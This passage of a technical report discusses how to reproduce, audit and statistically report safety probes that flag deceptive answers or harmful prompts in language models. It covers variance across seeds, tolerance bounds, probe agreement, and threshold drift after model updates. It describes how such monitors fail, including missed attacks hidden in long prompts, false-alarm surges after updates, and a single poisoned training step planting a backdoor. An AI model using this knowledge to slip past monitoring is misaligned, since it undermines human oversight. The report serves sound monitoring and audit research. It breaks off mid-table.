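- *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* describes 1,000 short trainings of a small network (2024) that ended with 1,000 different sets of weights. One training took 0.48 seconds with deterministic operations and 0.18 without.
- Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations of a language model so that batch size no longer affected them. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds.
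- The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *Detent* (2026) reports almost normal speed.
- *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends the method so that outputs also stay the same when a different number of GPUs share the model.

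Deterministic training has also reached very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic operations for pre-training, later training and everyday use, and reports minimal overhead. Each group of cores now keeps its own total instead of racing to update a shared one, and the program adds these totals in a fixed order. One purpose is debugging, because engineers can replay a run to look for the cause if the loss suddenly jumps.

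Getting the same bits on different kinds of hardware makes training far slower. Donaghy and colleagues did it for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs. Every device had to add in the same order, round in the same places and treat extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs do so. They calculated each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and made the data order independent of the number of machines. Training was about five times slower than with optimised PyTorch. The slowdown would hardly matter for a probe that trains in a minute, but it could make a large reward model much more expensive to train.

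### Checking a run from outside

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that it trained its reward model with a certain dataset, program and seed. The auditor could retrain the model and compare the weights. But if the hardware alone could change the weights, a mismatch does not prove that the developer lied.

In an older method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves the model at many points during training, and the auditor retrains a few short stretches and accepts results that are close enough to the saved ones. This tolerance also makes cheating possible, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cites work that found ways to forge such proofs. The paper proposes that the developer give the auditor extra information from the training run, so that an auditor with a different type of GPU can remove the effects of the hardware.

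Donaghy and colleagues do without a tolerance. For every step of training they published a hash, a short code that in practice changes if even one bit of the model's state changes. Anyone can replay a step on a single consumer device and check that the hash matches. The method has several limits:

- Nobody can replay the whole run on one such device, so the scheme relies on many volunteers to cover all 80,957 steps. A few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. If a developer had cheated in a single step, an auditor who replayed 1,000 random steps would have had about a 1.2% chance of finding it.
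- A successful audit establishes which data went into the model. It does not show that the data were harmless or that the labels were right.
- A company would probably share its training data, code and saved models only in confidence, if at all.
- The audit covers the run that the developer chose to disclose. If the developer trained 100 reward models and kept the best one, its run would pass just as easily.

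Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can avoid the need for access by showing that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reported in 2024 that practical versions for training existed only for simple methods such as linear and logistic regression. A linear probe is essentially a logistic regression, so it might be a good candidate. However, the proof would not show whether the activations came from the model that the developer named.

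### What an exact repeat says about other seeds

If an auditor repeats a run and gets the same probe, the developer has shown where the probe came from, which rules out undisclosed data and later tampering. The match doesn't show what training with a different random seed would produce.

In *GzDRL* (2026), a program learned to control a simulated hovering vehicle. Five runs with the same seed had identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds, and everything else unchanged, varied widely. Exact repeats all share one draw from the distribution whose standard deviation is $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ in the earlier formula, so they agree perfectly however large $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is. A file that lists five exact repeats therefore contains only one data point about the training method.

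Reusing a seed also doesn't make it fair to compare two methods on one run each. Suppose a developer adds new training texts for a non-linear probe, keeps seed 7, and sees the catch rate rise by two points. The new texts will have altered training at least as much as a one-bit change to a starting weight, and that small change was enough to make Summers and Dinneen's models vary about as much as new seeds did. The two extra points could easily be luck. To find out, the developer would need to compare probes trained with and without the new texts across several seeds.

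## How many training runs are enough, and how should their spread be reported?

The number of training runs needed depends on how much the runs vary and on what the developer wants to claim about them. For example, a developer that wants to know whether new training texts raised its probe's catch rate by two percentage points has to compare that gain with the spread between seeds. Suppose the standard deviation between single probes is 2.2 points, as it is for the invented probes below. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 20 probes trained with the new texts and 20 without. Detecting a four-point gain would take only about a quarter as many.

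### Runs and test answers are separate sources of error

Suppose a developer trains $R$ probes and tests each one on the same $N$ deceptive answers. The average score can be misleading because the runs happened to be good ones, or because the answers happened to be easy. It can also be off because particular probes happened to suit particular answers, which statisticians call an interaction. The variance of the average is

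$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{int}}^2}{RN}$$

With $R = 1$, this is the earlier formula for a single probe, except that $p(1-p)$ is now split into an item part and an interaction part.

As before, adding test answers does not change the first term, and adding runs does not change the middle one. If the 200 answers are unusually easy, a thousand retrained probes will all look better than they are.

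Differences between runs are easy to overlook because two runs can have the same score but make different errors. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes two training seeds that had identical scores on 1,000 test items but disagreed on 17 of them. Across twelve runs, 92.0% of the items came out right every time, 1.8% came out wrong every time, and the remaining 6.2% depended on the run.

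Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied the same formula, with an extra term for randomness in the test itself, to 60 small programs that had learned to fetch an object in a grid world. Half of them had a memory, and each played 64 test maps. For the programs without memory, results varied so much between maps that estimating their success rate on new maps to within five points would have required more maps, no matter how many seeds were used.

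An error bar needs the item term only when the claim is about accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, not just on a fixed set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two language models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The NIST analysis splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. It has no term for retraining, so a developer making a claim about the training procedure has to add the run terms.

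A small spread between seeds can therefore make a score look more certain than it is. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points when the same vision-language model was run three times on each of five tests with different seeds. It warns against treating this spread as a confidence interval on the scores, because the test items were the same in every run.

Related test items also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 200 deceptive answers come from only 20 conversations, the effective $N$ is between 20 and 200. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

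Judges that sample their verdicts add another source of noise, because they may grade the same answer differently the second time. Averaging several verdicts per answer helps only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where scores are yes-or-no and difficulty is evenly spread, a second attempt at each question cuts the variance by a third, and more attempts cannot cut it by more than two thirds in total.

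An error bar should come with a statement of what the developer repeated. *Projected Distillation* (2026) separates training seeds, which produce new models, from evaluation seeds, which draw new answers from the same model. Scores varied roughly fifty times as much between training seeds as between evaluation seeds. Three models trained with the same method scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a mathematics test. A standard 95% confidence interval for the method's average, calculated from those three scores, covers the entire scale from 0 to 1.

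When training has several stages, the earlier stages may need repeating too. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) studies methods that make a trained model forget some of its data. For many of these methods, repeating only the forgetting step did not give a reliable estimate of performance, because much of the variance came from the original training. Similarly, a developer that trains a probe ten times on the features of one sparse autoencoder still has only one training run of the autoencoder.

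### Five probes, worked through

Suppose the developer trains five probes on the same 4,000 answers, changing only the seed, and tests each on the same 200 deceptive answers. The developer sets each probe's threshold on separate validation data, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate. The numbers are invented.

| Seed | Flagged out of 200 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 190 | 95% |
| 8 | 178 | 89% |
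| 9 | 186 | 93% |
| 10 | 182 | 91% |
| 11 | 184 | 92% |

The mean is 92%, and the standard deviation between probes is 2.24 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the mean. With five runs, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from 89.2% to 94.8%. The interval describes the average probe on these 200 answers.

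To extend the claim to new answers of the same sort, the developer needs the other variances. It can estimate them from the full table of 1,000 hits and misses. Suppose the item variance is 0.041 and the interaction variance is 0.032. The five catch rates have a variance of 0.0005. The interaction accounts for $0.032/200 = 0.00016$ of this, which leaves 0.00034 for real differences between runs, or a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The formula then gives the standard error for any combination of probes and answers:

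| Probes | Test answers | Standard error of the mean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 200 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.0 |

With five probes and 200 answers, the 95% interval for new answers is roughly 88% to 96%. Variation between answers is now the largest source of uncertainty, so collecting more answers would narrow the interval much more than training another 45 probes.

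These estimates are rough. A standard deviation of 2.2 points measured over five runs is compatible with a true standard deviation between 1.3 and 6.4 points. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls three seeds the minimum for splitting up variance and cautions that the resulting shares are imprecise.

### The average probe and the next probe

A confidence interval for the mean narrows toward zero as the developer adds runs, even though the probes themselves vary as much as before. If a safety case commits the developer to retraining its probe after each model update, readers will want to know how bad one of those future probes might be, and they can't learn that from the interval for the mean.

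A tolerance bound can. Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, defines it by two percentages: the share of the population that the bound should cover, and the confidence that it really does. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the lower bound is

$$L = \bar{x} - k s, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}}\; t_{R-1;\,0.95}\!\left(\sqrt{R}\; z_{0.95}\right)$$

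Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the runs, $s$ is their standard deviation, $z_{0.95} = 1.645$, and $t$ is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t-distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom and the noncentrality in brackets. If the developer knew the true mean and standard deviation, $k$ would be 1.645. It is larger because the developer has to estimate both from a few runs.

*Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists $k = 4.202$ for five runs and 2.911 for ten, for 95% coverage at 95% confidence. The example's bound is $92 - 4.202 \times 2.24$, or 82.6%. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of probes trained this way would catch 82.6% or more of these 200 answers. This bound is nearly seven points below the bottom of the confidence interval for the mean, which comes from the same five runs. A developer that will train only one more probe can use a less demanding prediction bound, which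 is 86.8% here.

The calculation assumes a normal distribution even in the tail, where five runs provide almost no check on that assumption. Some training methods usually work but occasionally fail badly. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias models were outliers of this sort, and a developer whose five runs happened to include none would get a bound that was far too optimistic.

### When each run only passes or fails

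Another approach is to fix a pass mark and count how many runs reach it. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the method produces a passing probe with probability $p$, then $R$ independent runs all pass with probability $p^R$. After a clean record, the 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$p^R = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/R}$$

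This bound is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bounds, which Scholz (2007) derives and which hold at their stated confidence whatever the true probability is. The table compares it with the tolerance bound, which is calculated assuming that the mean stays at 92% and the standard deviation at 2.24 points.

| Runs | Lower bound on the pass probability if all pass | Factor $k$ | Tolerance bound in the example |
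|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 7.66 | 74.9% |
| 5 | 55% | 4.20 | 82.6% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.91 | 85.5% |
| 20 | 86% | 2.40 | 86.6% |
| 59 | 95% | 2.03 | 87.5% |

Five passes out of five are thus compatible with a method that fails almost half the time. If the pass mark in the example is 90%, only four of the five runs passed, because the run with seed 8 caught only 89%. The lower bound on the pass rate then falls to 34%.

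The usual textbook formula for a proportion's margin of error is unreliable for small numbers of runs. For five passes out of five, it gives 100% plus or minus zero. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a NIST guide to testing detectors, recommends exact or Bayesian methods for samples smaller than about 20 to 40.

Nuclear safety engineers have long used the figure in the last row. They simulate an accident many times with varied inputs and take the worst result as a bound. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, note that as few as 59 runs can be enough for 95% coverage at 95% confidence. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, calls that level of coverage and confidence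 standard. Engineers need 93 runs to use the second-worst result as the bound instead, and 124 to use the third-worst.

This method is needlessly conservative if the distribution is normal. In a test where the true 95th percentile was 1.645, Hallee and Metzroth obtained an estimate of 2.313, about 41% too high. Mendizábal Sanz remarks that a regulator may see an advantage in such conservatism because it adds safety margin. For a probe that trains in a minute, 59 runs are practical. For a large sparse autoencoder or reward model they probably aren't, and the developer will have to assume normality or make a weaker claim.

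Reducing each run's score to a verdict on whether it learned the task also loses information. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that detecting a ten-point difference in success rate between the programs with and without memory would take 11 pairs of runs, while detecting a ten-point difference in the share of runs judged to have learned the task would take 93. Many runs were close to the borderline, and when Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved versions of the 30 programs with memory, 8 of the verdicts changed.

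All these bounds assume independent runs. Five exact repeats with seed 7 count as one run. Partial dependence is harder to spot. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models ran on each of nine seeds, and each seed also fixed the topic. Results within a seed were so similar that the 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent ones. The topic seemed to explain 2% of the variance after the first three seeds, but it explained 69% after all nine. A developer that trains five probes on each of nine datasets should likewise not enter 45 in the formula as the number of independent runs.

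### Choosing the best run

Developers often train several probes and keep the best, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In the example that is 3.4 points, so the best of ten probes would typically score about 95.4% if the mean is 92%. The best of 100 probes would be on average 2.5 standard deviations, or 5.6 points, above the mean.

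A procedure claim describes what a training method usually produces, so the best run's score is the wrong number to report. Testing that run on new answers doesn't fix this, because it may really be better than the other runs and would then still score higher than a typical run.

A developer making a file claim can legitimately choose the best probe, since that is the probe users will get. Its score is biased only if the developer used the same test answers to choose the probe and to report its performance, because part of its lead then comes from suiting those particular answers. In the example, interaction accounts for about a third of the variance between the five scores, so about a third of any lead should disappear on new answers. Seed 7 scored 95%, three points above the mean, so the developer should expect it to catch about 94% of new answers.

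The remedy is to choose on one set of answers and report on another. The same rule appears in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a network of governments that includes the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. It recommends tuning an evaluation on one set of test items and taking the final result from a separate set that evaluators do not look at during tuning. It calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes when trying to bring out a model's full capabilities.

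### Registering the runs and the pass mark

A developer can also select without meaning to, by adding runs until the result looks good or by moving the pass mark. If the mark in the example were 85% instead of 90%, all five probes would pass and the bound would rise from 34% to 55%. That calculation is fair if the developer chose 85% beforehand, but not if it chose 85% after seeing that seed 8 had scored 89%.

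Discarding whole batches without reporting them has a similar effect. A method that passes 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing five times in a row. A developer that trains four batches of five has a nearly 19% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, which it could then report alone.

NAAIMES describes preregistration (agreeing on the research approach and objectives before collecting data) as best practice for AI evaluations. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, run several trials per test item, use power analysis where possible when choosing the number of items, and report uncertainty. NIST is preparing similar voluntary guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until the end of March 2026. Both documents concern tests of a finished model, so applying their advice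 to retraining probes or judges is an inference, although a natural one. An earlier working paper from the research institute RAND, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), came closer to the subject. It proposed that standards for evaluations could specify sample sizes, random seeds and statistical power, but did not suggest any numbers.

Reveron-Fonseca's study is a good example of how to do this for training runs. Before the first run, Reveron-Fonseca fixed the programs, the task, the training budget and a rule for generating the seeds in a plan file. The software stored a hash of the file and stopped if anyone changed the plan. For a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca set aside 64 new maps and opened them only after committing the analysis code.

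The plan for that experiment set a pass mark that required programs with memory to score at least 15 points higher than equally large programs given a clock instead of memory. They scored 3.3 points higher. This difference was statistically significant and might have passed for a confirmation without the pass mark, but Reveron-Fonseca had to report that the evidence did not support the hypothesis. The plan was not on a public platform, so outsiders have to trust that it came first. A developer could avoid this weakness by giving its plan to the auditor before training starts.

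The plan should also cover runs that crash or fail to converge. Suppose the developer trains six probes, five pass, and one never learns anything. If the developer drops the sixth from the record, the lower bound on the pass probability is 55%. If it counts the sixth as a failure, the bound is 42%. The second figure is right unless the training method includes a rule for detecting such runs and starting again. In that case, the description of the method should include the rule and how often the developer used it. An interruption unrelated to training need not count as a failure. When a restart and a memory shortage stopped two runs, Reveron-Fonseca repeated them with the same seeds and kept the partial results.

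### What the file may state

Suppose the developer in the example registered its five seeds in advance. It can now write a procedure claim:

"We trained five probes that differ only in seed and tested each on the same 200 deceptive answers. They caught 92% on average, with a range of 89% to 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If scores are roughly normally distributed, we are 95% confident that at least 95% of probes trained this way on this data would catch 82% or more of these answers."

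If the developer deploys seed 7 because it scored best, they need a fresh test to support the claim in the file. Suppose the probe flags 941 of 1,000 new deceptive answers. The file may then state: "The deployed probe, which we chose as the best of five, flagged 94.1% of 1,000 deceptive answers not used in training or selection (95% confidence interval 92.5% to 95.4%)." The developer would treat false alarms the same way, using upper bounds instead of lower ones.

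If the safety case needs future probes to catch at least 85%, five runs are too few, since the tolerance bound is 82.6%. The mean is 7 points, or 3.13 standard deviations, above 85%, so the developer needs a tolerance factor $k$ below 3.13. Nine runs would achieve this if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same. Five runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, so it would be safer to plan for more than nine. It would also be safer to register these as a new set and treat the first five only as a pilot.

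## Do retrained probes raise the same alarms?

The five invented probes in the worked example caught between 89% and 95% of deceptive answers, although they differed only in seed. A spread like that is plausible for a probe with hidden layers. Fully trained linear probes would show almost no spread, so a developer that changed only the seed would get five near-identical probes, not five independent runs. To learn anything from retraining a linear probe, the developer has to change something else, such as the training texts.

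### Training a linear probe

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe a typical recipe. They run 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts through a language model, record the activations at one layer and average them over the tokens of each prompt. They then rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives a vector $z_i$ for prompt $i$. With the label $y_i = 1$ for harmful prompts and $-1$ for harmless ones, training looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

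$$J(w,b) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i + b)}\right)$$

The sum is the logistic loss, which is small when harmful prompts get clearly positive scores and harmless ones get clearly negative scores. The first term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit peculiarities of the training prompts. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. Shire and Kim fit each probe on 80% of the prompts and use the rest to choose $C$ and the layer.

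The threshold is the lowest score that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reach. With 1,000 such prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so it depends a good deal on which prompts the team collected. Even for one fixed probe, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

### Why the seed hardly affects a linear probe

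The penalised loss has only one best $w$. Suppose two different weight vectors, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both reached the minimum, and consider the probe halfway between them. The logistic loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, so at the halfway point it is no higher than the average of its values at the two ends. The penalty is strictly lower there, because

$$\left\lVert \frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert w_1\rVert^2+\lVert w_2\rVert^2}{2} - \frac{\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert^2}{4}$$

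The halfway probe would therefore have a lower loss than the minimum, which is impossible. So training that runs to completion ends at the same probe wherever it starts.

This holds only if training runs to completion and includes a penalty. Activations often have more coordinates than there are training examples, in which case a linear probe can usually separate the training data perfectly. Without a penalty, the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and the result depends on where training starts and when it stops.

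Some researchers also use the word "seed" for a choice of data. Each of Duan's five seeds selected a different 85% of the training examples, and each of Shire and Kim's seeds selected a different 80%. Such seeds do change a linear probe, so anyone who lists five seeds in an audit file should state what the seeds controlled.

### Probes with hidden layers

A multilayer probe passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it. An attention probe also learns which tokens to give more weight. With $y_j$ for the output of the small network at token $j$, and learned vectors $q$ and $v$, the score of a simple attention probe is

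$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

The halfway argument fails for these probes. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the probe's scores unchanged. But halfway between the original and swapped versions, both units have the same averaged weights, and the probe usually performs worse. The loss therefore has several separate low points, and the starting weights partly determine which one training reaches.

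This fits what Kramár and colleagues found for Gemini, where the choice of seed mattered most for non-linear probes. Their test loss is a weighted average of error rates on new kinds of input. Choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data, rather than the median seed, lowered this loss by 0.008 on average across probe designs, and by 0.003 for the median design. Changing the design had a much larger effect. The median seed of the averaged linear probe had a loss of 0.064, compared with 0.025 for the best design. They recommend working on the design before tuning seeds.

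The seeds were more useful for judging whether one design was better than another. Kramár and colleagues estimated how often design A would beat design B if a team trained each with 100 seeds and kept the best probe of each design. Their three leading designs always or almost always beat the linear probes. When two of those three were compared with each other, each won about half the time, so the data gave no reason to prefer either.

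Long inputs caused failures that a new seed would probably not fix. The averaged linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks that Kramár and colleagues hid in very long prompts full of code. An ordinary attention probe missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. This is probably because averaging over so many tokens dilutes a short harmful request. The researchers selected a design that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which missed only 3% of the long attacks. Another design, which relies on the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of them but raised an alarm on 82% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

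### What to vary instead

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* has the most direct evidence on which choices matter for deception probes. The researchers train its probes with pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The same factual statement follows each instruction as the model's own words, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. The researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't just rely on whether the statement is true.

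The researchers trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, using different combinations of instruction pair, set of facts, layer (20, 25 or 31) and rule for selecting tokens. They tested each probe on small held-out samples from three deception datasets and calculated how much of the variance in performance each of these four choices explained. They repeated the analysis on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

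| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The unexplained share is larger than the shares of layer, facts and tokens combined. Some of it comes from interactions, since the effect of an instruction pair depended slightly on the facts. The researchers also tuned the penalty strength during the same sweep, which may explain some of the rest. The four choices did not include starting weights, which should contribute almost nothing for a penalised linear probe.

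These shares depend on the range of options the researchers tried. They tested a narrow range of layers, three from the middle and later parts of one model, but their instruction pairs ranged from white lies to forgery. A team that compared near-identical instructions across every layer could get a very different table. The analysis also covers how well probes rank answers, not how many alarms they raise at a fixed threshold. Still, the order of importance was the same on two quite different models, which is decent evidence that a developer should vary the instructions first.

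Whether a probe works can depend on the choice of instructions. On one set of questions, where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the probe with the standard instruction pair scored 0.374, which is worse than chance. A probe with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. A developer could fairly object that the best instruction pair for each test may have scored well by luck, so the researchers split each dataset in half, chose the best of 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. The choice was very stable on datasets where probes worked well and unstable where they worked badly.

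The training texts also matter when they differ in more than subject. Yoo and Skapars' role-play probe did poorly on sandbagging, although they showed that the model's activations contained the information the probe needed. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, even when restricted to the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. Yoo and Skapars then used labelled target examples to find 8 to 15 of these directions on which a probe trained only on role-play nearly matched those scores. When they instead asked a language model, without target data, to pick directions that sounded general, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading set but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

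According to *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts learn superficial patterns and do badly on new data, although the language models being probed classify the prompts well when asked directly. At least one replication should therefore use texts from a different source.

### Score, direction and individual cases

A retrained probe can match the original in its overall score, in the direction it reads, or in the individual answers it flags. A developer that has shown one of these has not shown the others.

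In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The "safety direction", the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, rotated by 17° to 35° between each base model and its successors. The probes' AUC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the same kind of prompts.

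A linear probe responds only to changes along its weight vector. If the direction separating the two classes rotates by an angle $\theta$, the old probe still picks up $\cos\theta$ of the separation, which is 82% at 35°. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy. A large angle between two probes is therefore weak evidence that either has stopped working.

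A stable score is also weak evidence for a claim about what a probe detects. Tsatsos compared his probes with classifiers that use only the words of a prompt. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately include alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On other prompts the advantage was as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sound harmful but aren't. This fault replicated across all four model families.

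Suppose two probes each catch 184 of 200 deceptive answers. They may not catch the same 184, so individual cases need a separate check. The table gives three hypothetical examples of how the two sets could overlap.

| | Same misses | Some shared misses | Almost no shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both probes flag the answer | 184 | 178 | 169 |
| Only the first flags it | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Only the second flags it | 0 | 6 | 15 |
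| Neither flags it | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| Catch rate of each probe | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement | 100% | 94% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated probes with the same catch rates, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e = 0.92^2 + 0.08^2$, or about 85%, so the probes in the last column, which agree on 85% of answers, agree no more often than chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar result for real interpretability tools. It compares circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, because they were right equally often and not on the same examples.

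A developer that has already split its variance into parts can estimate the disagreement without further tests. On average, two probes from the same method disagree on a share $2(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{int}}^2)$ of answers. With the figures from the five-probe example, that is about 6.5%, or 13 answers out of 200.

Agreement is even less informative for false alarms, because they are rare. If two probes each raise 100 false alarms on 10,000 honest answers, they agree on at least 98% of the answers even if they share no alarms. The number of shared alarms is a better figure to report.

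There is little direct evidence on how often retrained safety probes agree about individual answers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* comes closest, reporting correlations between the scores of probes trained on different instruction pairs. For six of these probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, the correlations were between 0.84 and 0.97. In another group, which included probes for concealment and overt lies, the average correlation was only 0.53.

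*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) counted changed verdicts directly, but for frozen probes that classified movie reviews and text messages. Khatri changed only the language model's batch size and numerical precision. When a probe read the 20th token of the model's reply, its accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 points, while 2.76% of its verdicts changed. Nearly all these changes occurred where rounding had led the model to write different words. Probes that read only the prompt changed fewer than one verdict in a thousand. Because accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual verdicts change, Khatri recommends reporting agreement on individual examples.

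Khatri also retrained every probe with the same seed and got identical accuracies. He did not try other seeds, so the study doesn't show how much probes retrained with different seeds would disagree. Changing the seed adds a source of variation to those he measured, so 2.76% is more likely to be too low than too high for probes that read generated text. He expects safety probes to be more sensitive than his because they work on harder cases with strict thresholds.

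*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that disagreement between equally good models is concentrated on particular examples, and that models agree most on the examples they usually get right. If probes behave the same way, the answers on which retrained probes disagree are likely to be the difficult ones, and an auditor could learn more from reading them than from a second average.

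### What to show again after a model update

Some independent evidence supports Duan's finding that fine-tuning damages frozen probes much more than quantization does. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports clear damage after fine-tuning for refusals, and no comparable drop from quantization alone. Both studies mainly measured how well the probe ranks prompts. A deployed probe also has a threshold, and an update can make it wrong while the ranking stays almost perfect.

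Shire and Kim froze both the probe and its threshold and tested them on 16 public model updates, some with two datasets, for 18 comparisons. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, an update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. The AUC fell by less than 0.006, and the probe would not have counted as stale under Duan's criteria in any of the 18 comparisons. Probes with one hidden layer had the same problem.

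The AUC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. For normally distributed scores, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 1% false alarm rate to 15%. In most of Shire and Kim's comparisons, changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores accounted for most of the change in false alarms.

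An update can also make a probe miss more harmful prompts. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the share caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC. Users would complain about a flood of false alarms, but missed prompts might go unnoticed.

The easiest check is to keep the harmless prompts that set the threshold, run them through the updated model and count the alarms. Across many layers of the models in their first set of comparisons, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on Duan's AUC criteria.

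Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the false alarm rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report it. Resetting doesn't guarantee the old catch rate, though. After the Mistral update with the worst false alarms, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. In Duan's experiments, probes for high-stakes situations lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but the share they caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

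Duan's other repair, which maps new activations back to old ones, should be rechecked for the same reason. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. When Shire and Kim fitted such maps and kept the old threshold, the false alarm rate was often still off by a factor of more than 1.5, in either direction. With one common type of map, this happened in every model they tested. A developer that uses a map should therefore also reset the threshold.

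The table lists what a file would need to show again. The list is an inference from these experiments, and no regulator has adopted it as a rule.

| What the developer did | What the file should show again |
|---|---|
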